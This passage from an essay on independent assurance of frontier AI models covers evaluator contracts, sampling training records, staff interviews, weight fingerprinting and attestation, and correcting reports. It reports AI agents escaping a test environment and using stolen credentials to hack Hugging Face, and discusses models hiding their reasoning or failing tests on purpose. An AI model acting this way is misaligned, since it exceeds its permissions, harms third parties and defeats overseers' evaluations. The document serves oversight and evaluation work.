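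OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR and the interpretability company Goodfire as the other two assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged employee-level access in September, and Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots, thinks they fall short of Altman's pledge, and finds it plausible that they satisfy OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord. If they do, a company can meet the accord's 31 December deadline for hiring auditors while giving them far less than full access.

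The contract should also say what the developer may remove from the report. After METR reviewed OpenAI's methods for assessing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to differences between a published paper and an earlier draft. METR had used those differences to discuss how OpenAI followed up one of METR's recommendations. OpenAI considers such drafts confidential. METR (2025) disclosed the edit and said its conclusions hadn't changed. The loss was small, but a reviewer who wants to report what a developer changed under pressure needs a contract that grants that right.

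*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before findings are published. That is reasonable for an exploitable security hole, but it makes much less sense for a false statement about training, which would still be false after the delay. A fixed limit of, say, 30 days would keep developers from using security fixes as an excuse to delay disclosure of false statements.

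### Records, samples and outsiders

An assurer who arrives just before release has missed much of the evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The agents were looking for information that would help them finish a task. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells monitoring tools and wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it stands to gain from this conclusion, but the point about timing seems right. The commissioner should schedule the inspection during training.

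To check the training statement, the inspector should read the program that computes the reward, the settings for each training environment, and the logs of what the grader received. A design document is a poor substitute because, as the Frontier Model Forum concedes, documents show how developers intended a system to work, not how it runs. For example, a design document would not show that the grader was accidentally receiving the reasoning.

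Sampling works only if the steps happen in the right order. First the developer hands over a numbered list of every training episode, and the assurer keeps a copy that the developer can't change. Then the assurer picks numbers at random, and the developer produces those episodes the same day. If the developer knew the numbers first, it could leave unfavorable episodes off the list, and if it had a month to respond, it could alter them before handing them over.

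The list could still be incomplete, and an outsider can help check it. Suppose a cloud company writes directly to the assurer that the developer used 10 million chip-hours between March and June, while the listed runs add up to 9.2 million. The other 800,000 may have gone to failed runs or unrelated research, and the developer should be able to show which. This comparison would expose a big secret training run but would probably miss a short one, because teaching a finished model to tidy up its reasoning might take well under 1% of the total.

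If a developer has its own data centres, there is no cloud company to ask, but the developer may have bought training examples from a supplier. The supplier can produce the instructions it gave its graders, which would show whether they were told to mark down suspicious reasoning.

### Interviews, and how staff channels close

Engineers know things that are never recorded. The assurer should choose which engineers to interview, perhaps from the list of people who changed the training code, and speak to them before they have read the company's official answers.

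The number of staff interviewed matters. Suppose one in five of the relevant staff knows something that contradicts the official answer and would mention it. A single interview, which is all METR managed in its 2025 review, has a 20% chance of reaching such a person. Ten interviews with randomly chosen staff have about an 89% chance. If half of those who know are afraid to speak, the chance with ten interviews drops to about 65%.

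Staff at OpenAI now have some reason to be afraid, whatever the truth about the recent firings. Around the start of October 2026, the company fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact when OpenAI brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. METR published a detailed report on the incident in late August, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

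OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, and that the company did not connect the firings with METR or the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI hasn't published the specific reasons.

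The three give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him in person, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that nobody had handled an investigation like this before, that OpenAI was writing its internal policies as it went along, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood at the time. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable, and says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

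Wang's case is separate from METR. She had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and the letter says the IT department failed to remove that access when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information about OpenAI's newer models to the press.

An outsider can't tell from this who is right. A company is entitled to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and it may have good reasons for not discussing the details. But whoever is right, an engineer may hesitate to answer an evaluator's question when a colleague whose job was to talk to METR says he lost that job over how he did it. The letter asks OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would protect both the company and its staff.

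The three also feared that their dismissal would become a pretext for ending OpenAI's work with METR. That hasn't happened, since METR is one of the four assessors OpenAI announced in November. The protocols published with the announcement cover employee discussions.

Whoever commissions an assurance should get the developer's written permission for employees to speak to the assurer, and have the developer send it to its staff before the first interview. The permission should name the assurer and the subjects employees may discuss, promise that no manager will sit in, and require the developer to tell the assurer if it dismisses or moves anyone who took part. An employee who stays within the permission can then prove it, though a company determined to punish people still could. The report should give the number of interviews the assurer asked for and the number it got.

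### Checking that it is the same model

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a second-place score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation, which gave long answers full of emojis. The version that people could download ranked around 32nd when LMArena added it.

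Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer and had misread the leaderboard's policy. The votes were real, and anyone who checked LMArena's counting would have found nothing wrong, but the votes were for the experimental version and not the model Meta had released.

A *cryptographic fingerprint*, or hash, prevents this kind of mix-up when the weights are public:

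1. Before testing, the assurer runs a standard program on the file of model weights. SHA-256, a common one, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing one number in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same one.
2. The assurer prints the string in the report. Nobody can work out the weights from it, so secrecy is no objection.
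3. After the release, anyone can run the same program on the public file and compare.

The assurer must also confirm that the machine answering its questions has loaded that file. The fingerprint should cover the standing instructions and safety filters used with the model, because a developer can change the model's behaviour a good deal without changing the weights.

Most leading models are available only through an interface, so the public never gets the file. *Hardware attestation* is a way to check a fingerprint on somebody else's computer:

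1. The chip maker builds a secret signing key into each processor and issues a certificate that lets others recognise its signature.
2. When the machine starts, the processor takes a fingerprint of the software it loads. That software then takes a fingerprint of the weights.
3. The user's computer sends a random number. The processor signs the number together with the fingerprints, so the developer can't reuse an old reply.
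4. The user's computer checks the signature against the certificate and the fingerprints against those in the assurer's report.
5. The signed message also includes the key for the user's encrypted connection. Without this, the developer could show the user one machine and answer from another.

The method works only if someone has read the software in step 2, because a fingerprint identifies a program without showing what it does. It also depends on the processor keeping its key secret from people with physical access to it. In October 2025, academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that extracted signing keys from Intel server processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack required physical access to the machines, which a developer with its own data centre has. So attestation protects well against carelessness, but much less well against a developer with skilled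 engineers and a strong motive.

A fingerprint can also fail to match for harmless reasons. Developers often store weights less precisely to make a model run faster, which changes the entire fingerprint but may hardly affect the model's answers. The assurer then has to rerun some of its tests on the released version.

Neither method shows how the developer trained the model. If training taught the model to hide its intentions, the fingerprint will still match. In principle, a developer could train a model on attested machines, which would tie the finished weights to a particular program and data set. The developer would have to decide to do this before training began, so the method can't help with a model that already exists.

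### After publication

In its last request before release, the assurer should ask the same officer to sign the same statements again with the new date. American deal lawyers ask for this at a closing, and it takes a few hours if nothing has changed. If something has changed, the officer will either say so or refuse to sign, and the assurer needs to know either way.

The developer should also promise to report later changes. The promise should list which changes count, because the term "material changes" would let the developer decide what is material. The list should include any further training, any new tool the model can use, any loosening of its safety filters, and any discovery that one of the signed statements was wrong. For a wrong statement, 72 hours seems a fair deadline. A developer can still ignore the promise, so the assurer should also put an expiry date on the report.

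Assurers also need a rule for correcting reports they have already issued. American auditors have one that applies when an auditor learns of a fact that existed when it signed a report and would have changed the report. If people are still relying on the report, the auditor must ask the client to tell them. If the client refuses, the auditor must warn the regulator and anyone it knows to be relying on the report. An AI evaluator that publishes online can do most of this with a dated notice at the top of the page, provided its contract lets it explain which premise failed. The old text should stay up below the notice so that people who acted on it can see what changed.

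### Two published starting points

These terms can draw on *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, which the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published in December 2025. Transluce, which founded and chairs the Forum, describes AEF-1 on its *Governance* page as a standard and checklist, and will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot.

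AEF-1 covers who the evaluator is and the terms it works on. For instance, it checks evaluators' employment and requires disclosure if a competitor owns the evaluator. Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, thinks its conflict-of-interest rules are full of loopholes. He says the employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also says the standard doesn't expressly forbid control by a competitor, is lenient about family and friends, and lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

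A commissioner can close most of these gaps by asking the extra questions. Bak-Coleman's other complaint, that an evaluator may go easy on a developer for fear of not being invited back, is harder to address. It would help if the contract covered the next three models and the developer couldn't cancel it because of a bad result.

AI Evaluator Forum has since asked for more in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which says that frontier AI companies shouldn't own or govern embedded evaluators or have other significant business with them. It also says evaluators should keep full editorial control, whereas Transluce's is subject to redactions and the bar on internal-only models. The letter calls for each company to embed several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements with one another and with company staff.

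The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report gives the developers' perspective and mostly covers what the assessor does. It divides that work into confirming the developer's own tests, trying different methods, and lending expertise. To confirm a test, assessors may rerun it, review its design, or follow the argument from the results to the safety claim. Since rerunning everything is expensive, they more commonly check only results that are surprising, critical to safety, or close to a danger threshold. This is a good approach for anyone with a limited budget. The report says it describes what member companies do or are considering, and does not set a standard.

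The evaluators and developers differ most on access. The evaluators want to see training, deployment and safeguards from inside the company, while the developers' report recommends sharing the minimum information necessary. The report also doesn't call for editorial control. Strict independence rules don't remove the need to rely on the developer, because an evaluator with no conflicts of interest may still have only the developer's word about training. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't ask developers to sign or prove such statements, so the commissioner has to require this in the contract.

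### What the checking costs in secrecy

Developers have serious reasons to keep assurers out. Each person given access is one more whom a thief could bribe or hack. An evaluator that works with several developers is an attractive target because it holds secrets from all of them. Its staff could also reveal one developer's methods to a rival through a careless remark.

An evaluator can protect confidential information well, but it takes a lot of work. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and runs background checks on the people it hires. Only the researchers on an evaluation can see the model's answers, and they refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even among themselves. METR also keeps a log of slips and near misses. A two-person evaluator would struggle to do all this, so strict security requirements will favour larger groups.

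An assurer can often get its answer without removing any data from the developer's premises. It can read the logs in the developer's office, or write a program that searches them there and reports only how many episodes had the fault. But if the developer supplies the computers, it may be able to see what the assurer searches for and learn where the assurer isn't looking.

Secrecy is therefore a good reason to limit who sees the training records and what they publish, but a poor reason to keep the records from every independent reviewer. It is hardly ever a reason to hide which premises the assurer took on trust, since "the developer told us this and we did not check it" reveals nothing a competitor could use.

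### A sample paragraph, before and after

A weak assurance about the invented model might read:

> We carried out a rigorous independent evaluation of Model X. Based on extensive testing and information provided by the developer, we found no evidence of dangerous capabilities and consider the model safe to release.

The same evaluator, after taking some of the steps above, could write this instead:

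> We conclude that Model X is unlikely to be able to break into a well-protected computer network without human help. We did not assess other dangers. The conclusion covers the version whose fingerprint we print below, and it expires on 31 March or when the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools, whichever comes first. It depends on four premises. The first, which we tested, is that the model fails at hard tasks. In three weeks we set it 200 tasks, and it failed 57 of the 60 hardest. The second, which we checked in part, is that training did not teach the model to hide its reasoning. The head of training signed a statement that graders saw the reasoning in fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes. We read 300 episodes, chosen at random from the developer's list, and found no fault. That gave us about a 95% chance of finding a fault present in 1% of episodes, but very little chance of finding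 one as rare as 1 in 10,000. We could not confirm that the list was complete. If this premise is false, the model may have failed our tests on purpose, and nobody should rely on our conclusion. The third, which the developer told us, is that the public will get the version we tested. We will repeat 40 of the tasks on the public model within a week of release and publish the results. The fourth, which the developer also told us, is that it showed us every relevant result of its own. We asked to interview ten of its staff and it allowed four, none of whom contradicted it. The developer paid us nothing. It could remove trade secrets from this report but could not block it. It removed one passage, about the size of its training runs, which does not affect the conclusion. If we learn that any of the four premises is false, we will say so at the top of this page.
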